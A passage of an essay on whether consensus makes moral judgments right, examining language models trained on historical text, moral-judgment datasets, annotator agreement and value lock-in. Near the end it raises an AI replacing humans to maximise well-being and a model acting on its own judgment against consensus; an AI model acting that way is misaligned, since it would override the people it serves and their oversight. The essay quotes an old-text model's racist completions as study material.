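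Since nobody knows which practice is the catastrophe, Williams recommends preparing to find and stop it. He wants more research in ethics and science, and laws that later generations can easily change. He admits that extreme measures might themselves be wrong. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861, hoping to prevent a civil war. It would have barred the federal government from ever abolishing slavery and blocked any later amendment on the matter. Williams thinks that even slavery's supporters should have opposed it, because they might have been wrong. Too few states ratified the amendment for it to take effect.

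## Language models trained on the writing of earlier periods

Researchers have built language models tied to the writing of one period, much as the Corwin Amendment would have tied later generations to the moral judgments of 1861. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Most learn largely from the modern internet. A *period-trained language model* learns from text written before a chosen year, so people can ask it moral questions and see how a model fitted to an earlier period answers them.

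Even if agreement made things right, a language model trained on writing from 1930 might not show what was right in 1930. It could reproduce what most people thought, what published writers thought, or an unsettled dispute among those writers.

### Training a model on old text

Telling a modern model to pretend that the year is 1913 doesn't work well. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, compares such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who can't forget that the Second World War followed. Their team at the University of Zurich instead trained its own four-billion-parameter models, called Ranke-4B, only on text from before fixed dates. It trained one model on text up to 1900, then trained copies of it further on text up to 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946.

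*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes how a larger model, talkie, which appeared in April 2026, was built. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Its developers stopped at the end of 1930 because works published up to then are out of copyright in the United States. All of the text had to come from paper, and the older scanning software they relied on makes many mistakes, but newer software sometimes inserts modern facts.

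At that stage talkie could only continue a text. To make it answer questions, Levine and colleagues trained it on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Then they had a modern model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade how well talkie followed instructions, and trained talkie to get better grades. Its average grade rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on conversations between talkie and another Claude model.

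So talkie is not purely a product of its period. Levine and colleagues accept that the grading "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically", and after it an earlier version answered in lists, like a web article. Claude graded how well talkie followed instructions, not its moral opinions, but a modern grader might still prefer milder answers. *Pretraining Language Models on Historical Text* (2026) presents a similar model, TypewriterLM, which learned only from English text written before 1913. Its makers designed a new method for this last stage of training to keep it consistent with the period.

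Later knowledge also gets in through the texts themselves. A library may record the wrong date, or a modern editor may have added an introduction to an old book. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, and the filter seems to have mostly worked, because talkie predicts descriptions of events after 1930 less well than descriptions of earlier ones. But talkie still contains some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The Ranke team said in an online exchange (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025) that it drops documents from sources with doubtful dates and assumes the latest date when a document has several possible ones.

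For moral questions, modern opinions that leak into the training data matter more than modern facts that do. A modern introduction to a nineteenth-century defence of slavery would probably condemn it, and a model trained on both texts would seem closer to present opinion than the old book was.

### An experiment with talkie

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, tested whether using talkie changes how people see the past. Many people believe that others used to be kinder and more honest, although surveys over several decades show little change in how people rate the morality of their own time. The researchers recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned 121 to talkie and 119 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

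They needed moral questions that would have made sense in 1930, so they took twelve from old surveys, mostly Gallup polls, and turned them into unfinished sentences. The 1936 question about wives who earned money, for example, became a sentence about a married woman "taking a paying job", with blanks for a verdict and a reason. The other sentences were about:

- contraception, abortion and sex before marriage
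- interracial marriage and same-sex relations
- women in high political office and openly gay teachers
- euthanasia, spanking, the death penalty and police permits for guns

The two models produced opposing completions on ten of the twelve. Talkie's completion for interracial marriage was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Its completions also described spanking a child as justifiable because spanking keeps him from doing worse, and the death penalty as justifiable because no punishment for murder could be too severe.

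The completion about interracial marriage is consistent with the views of the 94% of Americans who disapproved of it in 1958. But "unsuccessful" is a prediction about how such marriages turn out, not quite a judgment that they are wrong. Like Alexander Stephens's claim about racial inequality, it is a factual claim that evidence could refute.

The researchers had each model complete each sentence 25 times and then chose one clear answer, usually from the side the model had taken most often. In 94 of its first 300 completions, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side, so the researchers made it choose. The participants therefore saw a sharper contrast between the two models than they would have found by talking freely to both.

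Before using a model, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. They then chatted with their model, tried to guess how it had completed four of the sentences, chatted again and repeated the ratings.

| Model used | People 100 years ago, before | People 100 years ago, after |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | 5.49 | 4.66 |
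| GPT-5.5 | 5.54 | 5.39 |

Ratings of people today hardly moved in either group. At the start, the talkie group rated people 100 years ago 0.80 points above people today, and by the end that gap had disappeared. Participants reported that talkie changed how they saw the past, but there was little sign that it made them reconsider their own values. One participant, however, wondered "what we believe now that future generations will find shocking", which is Evan Williams's question about ongoing moral catastrophes.

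Yakura and colleagues warn that talkie does not establish what people in 1930 believed. They describe it as an extension of what people wrote and what others preserved. But the participants apparently used it as evidence of those beliefs, since they lowered their ratings of people 100 years ago after seeing its answers. Those answers can't show whether the new ratings are more accurate than the old ones.

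The ratings also concerned kindness and honesty, but participants mostly asked talkie about women, race, homosexuality and similar subjects, where they expected old views to differ most from their own. A person can be honest and kind to their neighbours and still disapprove of interracial marriage. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that these subjects may have caused part of the effect. They measured the effect only minutes after the conversation, and GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in size, style and ability as well as in date. A better comparison would use the "modern twin" that Levine and colleagues built, which has talkie's design but was trained on modern web pages.

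### Majority, print or argument

Yakura and colleagues also compared talkie's side with the majority in the oldest available poll for the eight questions that came from Gallup. The two matched on five. Tossing a coin for each question would produce at least five matches 36% of the time, so this is very weak evidence that talkie reproduces majority opinion. The comparison is also a poor test because Gallup began polling only in 1935 and first asked some of these questions in the 1960s, so a mismatch may mean only that opinion had changed since 1930.

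There is reason to doubt that talkie would match the majority. Training adjusts a model to predict text, so someone who wrote ten books has far more influence on talkie than someone who wrote none. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, an essay on the blog Res Obscura, describes the characters talkie produces. They often live in London and have occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman, much like the well-off, literate people who published in English in the nineteenth century.

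Enslaved people made up 57% of South Carolina's population in 1860, and hardly any of them could publish anything there. A language model trained only on what South Carolinians printed that year would learn almost entirely from the other 43%. It would probably defend slavery, although most of the state's inhabitants probably did not approve of it. Its makers would have let slaveholders decide whose opinions counted, as a majority relativist does by counting only voters.

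Developers can change how much each text counts, which may help where adding more text from the same presses would not. The Ranke team keeps duplicates, reasoning that a document found in several collections probably circulated more widely at the time and should have more influence. This is closer to counting readers than authors, though it still leaves out people who could not read. But a book may be in many modern collections because later readers admired it, as they admire Douglass's autobiography. Later moral judgment then affects the model even if the training data contains no later text.

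Göttlich and colleagues report a broader warning from Ahmad, a researcher who contributed to their workshop, that a model may reproduce colonial hierarchies. What it learns depends partly on which documents survived, which ones libraries have scanned and which languages dominate.

Printed texts also contain dissent. Wollstonecraft, Walker and Douglass all published long before 1931, and so did their opponents. Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026) points out that 1930 is only the latest date of talkie's texts. A model that has learned from both sides of an argument can continue either one. It will most likely continue the opening lines of an abolitionist newspaper with more abolitionism, and it should continue those of a planters' magazine very differently.

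Some of that argument is visible in talkie's answers. Its completions about euthanasia and spanking were sometimes favorable and sometimes unfavorable. Participants also noticed that its answers supported equality in the abstract but contradicted it in judgments about particular groups. Douglass had found the same inconsistency in Americans in 1852.

A period-trained model's output therefore resembles a printed argument more than a single view. Getting one moral judgment from it requires choosing a speaker or a way of counting completions. Yakura and colleagues usually took the side that most of talkie's completions favoured, but that majority doesn't show how many people held the view. Levine and colleagues also used etiquette manuals and encyclopedias to teach talkie to answer questions. Such books describe what respectable people already accept, so they may have pushed talkie towards conventional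 answers.

The argument also can't continue inside the model as it did in society. John Newton, for example, came to see the slave trade differently after years as a captain. Participants who pointed out talkie's inconsistencies could change its replies within a conversation, but its parameters stayed the same, so the next participant started with the same model.

Researchers could train a model further on later text, though. Yakura and colleagues suggest taking two copies of a 1930 model and training both on text from the years up to 1950, one with material about the Second World War and one without. Comparing them would be an interesting way to study attitudes to eugenics, which became much more negative after the war. But nearly all the text of those years mentions the war, so researchers would have to construct the collection that leaves it out, and they would have no real record to check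 the result against.

### Extrapolating moral change

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, had already tried to learn from moral change. They worried about value lock-in, the lasting entrenchment of one set of values, and thought AI systems might help avoid it by imitating how people have improved their moral beliefs. To study this, they needed something to represent the people of each century.

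They collected 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022 and made 18 models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Each began as Llama 3, a modern model from Meta, and then received further training on text from its century, whereas talkie learned only from old text. Another modern model had already cleaned the text and translated its older English into modern English.

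To compare the models, Qiu and colleagues used 5,104 questions. One asks whether it is more important to be a team player than to express oneself. The answers give each model a score on 19 dimensions, which cover such things as fairness, loyalty to one's group and views about the nature of the world. If *u* and *v* are two models' lists of scores, then:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (|*u*| |*v*|)

The result is 1 when the two lists are in exact proportion. The researchers then set three tasks for an AI model that meets the centuries one after another:

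- In the following task, it has to match the values of the current century.
- In the predicting task, it learns from the current century but scores more for matching later ones.
- In the co-evolving task, its answers also help to train the simulated people, and the score depends on how close *they* come to the values of later centuries.

The simplest approach is to fit the AI to each century's preferences as they arrive. The alternative is to extrapolate. Let *w*ₙ be the preference on one question in century *n*, with 1 for approval and −1 for disapproval. The paper's formula can draw a straight line through the last two centuries, or a curve through the last three:

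straight line, one century ahead: 2*w*ₙ − *w*ₙ₋₁

curve, two centuries ahead: 6*w*ₙ − 8*w*ₙ₋₁ + 3*w*ₙ₋₂

Suppose the answers from the eighteenth-century model approve of slavery and those from the nineteenth- and twentieth-century models disapprove. The straight line gives −2 + 1 = −1, so it forecasts continued disapproval. The curve gives −6 + 8 + 3 = 5, so it forecasts strong approval of slavery in the twenty-second century. The curve doesn't take into account why people turned against slavery, and it bends back toward approval because the change stopped once everyone disapproved.

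This table gives the best score of each approach on each task:

| Approach | Following (maximum 8) | Predicting (maximum 45) | Co-evolving (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the current century | 7.03 | 31.68 | 38.65 |
| Straight line, one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Curve, two centuries ahead | 6.75 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

An AI that only followed values, without making predictions, scored highest on the task of predicting later values. Extrapolation scored highest only on the co-evolving task, by just 0.31 points.

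The ranking also depends on the training method. The researchers used two standard ways of fitting a model to preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a separate model to score answers, and direct preference optimisation skips that step. Following scored highest in the predicting task with direct preference optimisation, but with reinforcement learning, extrapolation beat it by 29.49 to 23.25. Combining reinforcement learning with extrapolation also left the AI unable to follow instructions in the co-evolving task, so the researchers recorded no score. They ran these comparisons only on the smaller models, and describe the results as exploratory and "far from conclusive".

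Following current values may predict the next century's values well because moral values change slowly. Another possible reason is that the models standing in for each century are too much alike. The models for all nine centuries gave very similar answers on basic moral concerns. Qiu and colleagues suggest that these parts of morality have been relatively stable, but the models also share everything Llama 3 learned before it was trained on the historical texts. The researchers concede that their models have "limited ability" to reflect historical trends in values. The texts are overwhelmingly in English, and the mixture of sources changes from century to century, so an apparent change in values may only reflect a change in which texts libraries kept.

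They think new concepts have driven much of moral progress, and they see this as a deeper problem for extrapolation. Extrapolation can strengthen, weaken or reverse an answer to an existing question, but it can't add a question nobody has thought of. A forecaster with only Aristotle's categories might predict more or less sympathy for natural slaves without ever asking whether anyone is a slave by nature.

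Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress. But in their scoring of the predicting task, a match with a later century also makes up for poor matches with earlier ones, so an AI that matched the twenty-first century perfectly would get full marks in every round. They can reply that a test needs known answers, and that a method that works on the past could help with the future. This is reasonable if the aim is to forecast opinion. As a measure of moral progress, though, the scoring treats present values as the best anyone could have reached, even though the project began from the worry that those values contain errors nobody has noticed.

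## Value models fitted to present-day judgments

A *value model* is an AI model that developers train to predict, produce or act on human moral judgments. Most learn from people alive now. Qiu and colleagues warn that training on human feedback passes on to the model the moral blind spots of the people who give it. But if a society's agreement makes something right, as the constitutive view holds, then the society as a whole has no moral blind spots to pass on.

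### From judgments to labels

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, built an early collection of moral judgments for AI models, called ETHICS. It has more than 130,000 examples. In one part, a narrator describes doing something, and the model has to predict whether people would say the narrator clearly should not have done it. The researchers made this part in four steps:

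1. Paid online workers wrote pairs of short scenarios. In one the narrator does something clearly wrong, and in the other the narrator does not.
2. Other workers labelled each scenario again, and the researchers threw out those with low agreement.
3. For longer scenarios, the researchers used a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They kept posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement.
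4. They trained existing language models further on the labelled scenarios, so that the models' outputs matched the labels more often.

The best model on this part matched 90% of the labels in an ordinary test and 63% in a deliberately harder one. The workers who labelled the scenarios came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Annotators in India matched 93.9% of their labels on the test scenarios.

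Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive subjects such as capital punishment because they wanted clear cases. But a clear case is only one on which people now agree. In 1958, 94% of Americans disapproved of interracial marriage and 4% approved, so 96% of those with an opinion disapproved. A filter set at 95% would have kept the question and labelled such marriages wrong. By 1968 the figure had fallen to 78%, and the filter would have dropped the question. In 2021 it would have kept it again, with the opposite label. Such a filter removes a moral question while people are changing their minds about it and keeps it when hardly anyone has doubts. (Hendrycks and colleagues also removed highly political or sexual posts, which might have excluded this question in any year.)

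In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgments from part of ETHICS and other collections. Users typed in an action and got a verdict. Delphi labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It matched 92.8% of the judgments held out of its training data. The public sent it more than four million queries.

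Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a model of what people think and did not endorse its verdicts. They warned that such a model picks up prejudices that its annotators share, so they included examples meant to reduce racism and sexism. Choosing examples for that purpose requires a standard other than the annotators' agreement.

Chatbot developers now often ask people which of two answers is better and train the model towards the preferred ones. They still have to combine many people's judgments into one target.

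### Two readings of a perfect score

Let *A*(*x*) be the combined label for a case *x*, *M*(*x*) the model's output, and *R*(*x*) whether the act in that case really is wrong. The two views of agreement give different accounts of what the model should match:

- **Constitutive reading.** The target is the combined label. *R*(*x*) = *A*(*x*) by definition, so a model that matches every label cannot be wrong.
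- **Evidential reading.** The target is *R*(*x*), which nobody observes directly. Labels are noisy signs of it, so a model that matches every label is wrong wherever the labels are.

Jiang and colleagues wanted only to predict opinion, which doesn't require either reading. On the constitutive view, a model that perfectly predicted what people think would therefore be correct about morality too.

If, to use invented numbers, a model matches 93% of the labels on a set of yes-or-no questions, then on the constitutive reading no labels are mistaken and the model is wrong 7% of the time. On the evidential reading, labels can be mistaken. If 10% of them are, the model's error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 17%. It is 3% if the model departs from the labels only where they are mistaken, and 17% if it departs only where they are right, because it then copies every mistaken label and adds errors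 of its own. The model scores 93% in both cases. A model that scored 100% would copy every mistaken label and be wrong 10% of the time.

### What more annotators can fix

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to collect more of them. Condorcet, the French philosopher who wanted to end slavery slowly, worked out in the 1780s when this helps. Suppose that 11 annotators answer a yes-or-no question independently and that each has a chance *p* of being right. The majority is right if at least six of them are:

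chance that the majority is right = Σ C(11, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)¹¹⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 6 to 11

C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* annotators out of 11. The table also gives the result for other numbers of annotators.

| Chance that each annotator is right | 1 annotator | 3 annotators | 11 annotators | 101 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 8% | under 0.1% |

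Adding annotators removes the effect of individual carelessness, but when most people share an error, it also makes the combined label almost certain to contain that error.

The labels also can't show which row of the table applies. If each annotator has a 70% chance of being right, about 70% of them will give one answer and 30% the other. The split will be the same if each has a 30% chance of being right, but the larger group will be wrong. Telling these cases apart requires other information, such as what the annotators stood to gain, what they knew about the people affected, or what reasons they gave.

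Condorcet's result also requires independence. If all 11 annotators copied the same source, their majority would be no more reliable than that source. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the Delphi project, points out that one Reddit forum supplies much or all of the material in three of Delphi's source collections. For much of that material, Reddit supplied only the situations and paid workers wrote the moral judgments, so the problem is less serious than the shared source suggests. Still, 1.7 million judgments about overlapping situations provide much less evidence than 1.7 million independent ones would.

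People also change their judgments when they learn what others think. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, gave 2,159 people everyday dilemmas from the same kind of Reddit forum. Participants gave a verdict and said how confident they were. Some then saw how Reddit users had split, some saw how certain each side was, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then answered again, without having seen any arguments.

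In the control group, 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning that the person changed sides or became less confident. Among people who saw how Reddit users had divided, 15.9% of judgments weakened. The rate was 27.3% for those who learned that they were in a minority and 7.9% for those in the majority. Most judgments did not weaken, and the experiment measured only immediate reactions. But Reddit users can read other people's verdicts before giving their own, so an agreement rate of 95% on such a forum may partly reflect people following one another.

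Participants' views weakened less when they saw that like-minded people were certain, even when they also saw how opinion had divided. Chen and colleagues call this double-edged, because it could help a minority hold on to a correct view or protect a mistaken one. For example, an abolitionist in Boston and a planter in Charleston could both find many people who confidently shared their views on slavery.

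### What a majority label leaves out

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on how researchers label data. They object to treating annotators as "noisy sensors" whose disagreements are errors to remove. Annotators notice different things. For example, they are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group, and in one study, changing who sat on a hypothetical jury changed 14% of verdicts on whether comments were toxic. A majority vote erases such differences, and recruiters make this worse when they prefer annotators who rarely disagree with the rest.

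Some annotators risk losing pay if the client rejects their labels, so they try to guess what the client wants. Their agreement is then evidence of what they think the client believes. Increasingly, annotators only check labels generated by a model. People tend to accept a plausible suggestion, so the check adds less independent evidence than a fresh judgment would.

The evidential reading also treats labels as noisy signs, but it doesn't imply that the minority is the source of the noise, which is the assumption Munir and colleagues attack. If researchers had surveyed South Carolina's free population in 1850 and given less weight to anyone who often disagreed with the others, they would have discounted the few abolitionists. Someone who uses labels as evidence should want to know who disagreed and why.

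Recording disagreement does not settle who is right, and some disagreement comes from carelessness. A dataset that recorded the 94% and the 4% in 1958 would still have given most weight to the 94%, but it would have preserved the minority's answer for later researchers to revisit. Munir and colleagues also want people to treat labels as tied to the time they were made. They mention image labels about race and weight that became more common during social unrest and then stayed fixed in the datasets. Both readings allow for new labels when opinion changes, but the new labels can show that the old ones were always mistaken only on the evidential reading.

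A majority label also leaves out people's reasons. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues had three people label each of 500 cases from ETHICS and explain their answers. Three leading models from early 2026 or earlier matched the majority label in 88% to 89% of cases, but often gave different reasons. In one case, the question is whether a driver should pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver's excuse is "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators said it had nothing to do with the toll, while all the models classed it as morally wrong.

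The reasons matter because two people who agree for different reasons may disagree about the next case. In the 1850s, some white Northerners opposed the spread of slavery because it was unjust, and others because they did not want to compete with slave labour. Their agreement was a poor guide to their views on equal rights.

Machidon and colleagues found a smaller difference than their title suggests, though. On a scale where 1 means choosing exactly the same moral principles, the annotators' overlap with one another on everyday wrongs was only 0.42, and their overlap with the models was 0.35. The models' overlap with one another was 0.69, so a developer who replaced three annotators with three of these models would probably get less varied evidence. There were also only five annotators, with similar Central European backgrounds. And the reasons in a model's output may not be what produced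 its answer.

### Models that move away from the average

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate 116 possible wrongs from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"), and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. The models tended to rate cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty as more serious than the Americans did, and disloyalty, disobedience and violations of sanctity as less serious. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

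If the judgment of present-day Americans makes things right, this trend is a growing error. On the evidential reading, distance from the average doesn't show whether a model is improving, because it leaves out the direction. Moving away from American opinion on interracial marriage would have made a model better in 1958 but worse in 2021.

The greater concern for harm and fairness that Kirgis found resembles the liberal values on which Huemer thinks societies are converging. Calling this progress would assume that loyalty and authority deserve less weight than Americans give them, which is part of what people disagree about. The trend also has other possible explanations. American liberals give more weight to care and fairness than conservatives do, so a model could move away from the average by moving towards liberals. Developers may also have trained their models to avoid cruel or unfair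 answers. Kirgis did not test where the differences came from, and considers the results preliminary.

### How an error could become permanent

People have built moral judgments into lasting things before. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) gives the example of an interstate highway in Atlanta that planners routed to separate white and Black neighbourhoods. Such a road can outlast the opinions of its planners. Unlike a road, a value model can converse with its users and so influence the opinions that developers later use to train its successor.

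Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe this loop mathematically. In their model, *N* − 1 people and one AI system are trying to estimate some unknown quantity:

1. Each person makes noisy observations and forms a belief, held with some degree of confidence.
2. The AI system combines everyone's beliefs. It multiplies each person's confidence by λ₁, its trust in people.
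3. Each person combines the AI's answer with their own observations, after multiplying its confidence by λ₂, their trust in the AI.
4. The AI learns from these revised beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

The people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, but it already contains their earlier beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice. Each full cycle multiplies the confidence that comes back to them from earlier beliefs by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. People's beliefs eventually approach the truth if this number is at most 1, but are certain to settle on something false if it is greater than 1.

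With 100 people and one AI system, *N* is 101, and the threshold is 100λ₁λ₂ = 1. If both kinds of trust are 0.09, the multiplier is 0.81, and after ten cycles an early mistake has 12% of its original weight. If both are 0.12, the multiplier is 1.44, and after ten cycles the mistake has 38 times its original weight. People's new observations add confidence at a steady rate, while the weight of the old beliefs compounds.

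Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, since trust only slightly above 0.1 is enough here. This low threshold depends on the AI adding up people's confidence as if each person were a separate source. If the AI averaged their confidence instead, with λ₁ = 1/(*N* − 1), the multiplier would be just λ₂, and lock-in would require people to give the AI's answer more weight than its stated confidence warrants. They also note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, and that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge work against lock-in.

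They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person. Each copy held an opinion on a question from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It then consulted an "authority", played by the same model, whose views had been learned from the group. On all four questions, the opinions varied at first but ended up close together, near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can produce agreement among language models. It is weaker evidence about people, who differ from one another far more than copies of one model do and keep meeting new evidence.

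The evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages, drawing on about 840,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three updates to the models. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures showed less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence early-stage. Variety may also fall because people ask about a narrower range of subjects, even if they don't agree more about any of them.

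The model of the loop assumes that there is a moral truth that people can get wrong. On the constitutive view, human agreement makes values right, so there is no moral error to lock in, and a developer whose chatbot persuaded most people to share its values would have made those values right.

### Leaving room for revision

Gabriel and Ghazavi want designers to guard against moral error by following a vision of a good life that is widely endorsed and sensitive to the needs of different communities. This protects users from the peculiar opinions of a few engineers, but not from an error that nearly everyone shares. In a footnote, Gabriel and Ghazavi ask what designers should do when "society as a whole is in a state of error" and refer to the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who thinks some institutions and social practices make such errors less likely. Petitioning a legislature, as Black men did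 in Boston, may be one such practice.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) accepts that present values contain moral failures and that if the ancient Greeks had built powerful AI, they would have given it values people now reject. It proposes that developers treat current values as a starting point, keep AI systems under control, and change the systems' goals as people discover their own moral mistakes. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) adds that nobody should build a moral system permanently into AI, even if everyone agreed on it tomorrow.

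Allowing values to change is much better than fixing today's labels permanently, but it is of little use unless people keep discovering moral mistakes. They are less likely to do so if they take their moral opinions from models trained on today's consensus.

One proposal for taking other views into account is a "moral parliament", in which an AI system simulates representatives of different moral outlooks and acts on their joint decision. Someone has to allocate the seats. If designers in 1860 had allocated them by the opinions of South Carolina's voters, enslaved people would have had no representative. Designers today would have to decide whether anyone represents animals or people not yet born.

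In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) propose that researchers build AI systems that do moral philosophy, partly because humanity's moral development is probably unfinished. Such systems might make new arguments or point out inconsistencies in people's views, which could be very useful, as Douglass's speech was. But Stephens also removed an inconsistency, by giving up equality, so a system that only made people's beliefs consistent could make their views better or worse.

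### Departing for the worse

A model that can disagree with the consensus can also be wrong when the consensus is right. People who reject accepted opinion do not always improve on it; Stephens and the early eugenicists, for example, thought they were ahead of their time.

Greater intelligence would not remove this risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* points out that someone who expects smarter AI to be kinder must assume that reasoning can discover moral truths, that those truths would be good for humans, and that the AI would act on them. An AI system that aimed only to maximize total well-being, for example, might conclude that it should replace humans with beings that need fewer resources to keep happy. A moral realist may accept the first assumption and still doubt the other two.

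Even a model that is good at finding moral errors could do more harm than good by acting on its findings. Suppose the consensus is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and wrong on 10. A model correctly rejects the consensus on 6 of the 10, but also wrongly rejects it on 9 of the 90. If the model acts on all 15 rejections, it makes 13 mistakes, 4 that it shares with the consensus and 9 of its own, while a model that simply followed the consensus would make 10. To do better than the consensus, it would have to wrongly reject fewer than 6 of the 90. These numbers are invented, but the same problem can arise wherever the consensus is usually right, because even a small rate of false alarms can add more errors than the model corrects.

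The calculation counts all mistakes equally, although one correct departure about something like slavery could outweigh many wrong ones about manners. But a wrong departure could be just as serious, and nobody would know beforehand whether a departure was correct.

This is a reason for caution about letting a model act against the consensus, but a much weaker reason to stop it from objecting. The Germantown settlers could not free anyone by writing to their Quaker meeting, but they gave reasons that other people could examine. If a model does the same, people can check its facts, consult those affected and reject the argument if it is bad. Unlike the settlers' letter, though, one model may give the same objection to millions of people. If many of them came to agree, their agreement would be weak evidence that the objection was right, since they would all have got it from the same source.
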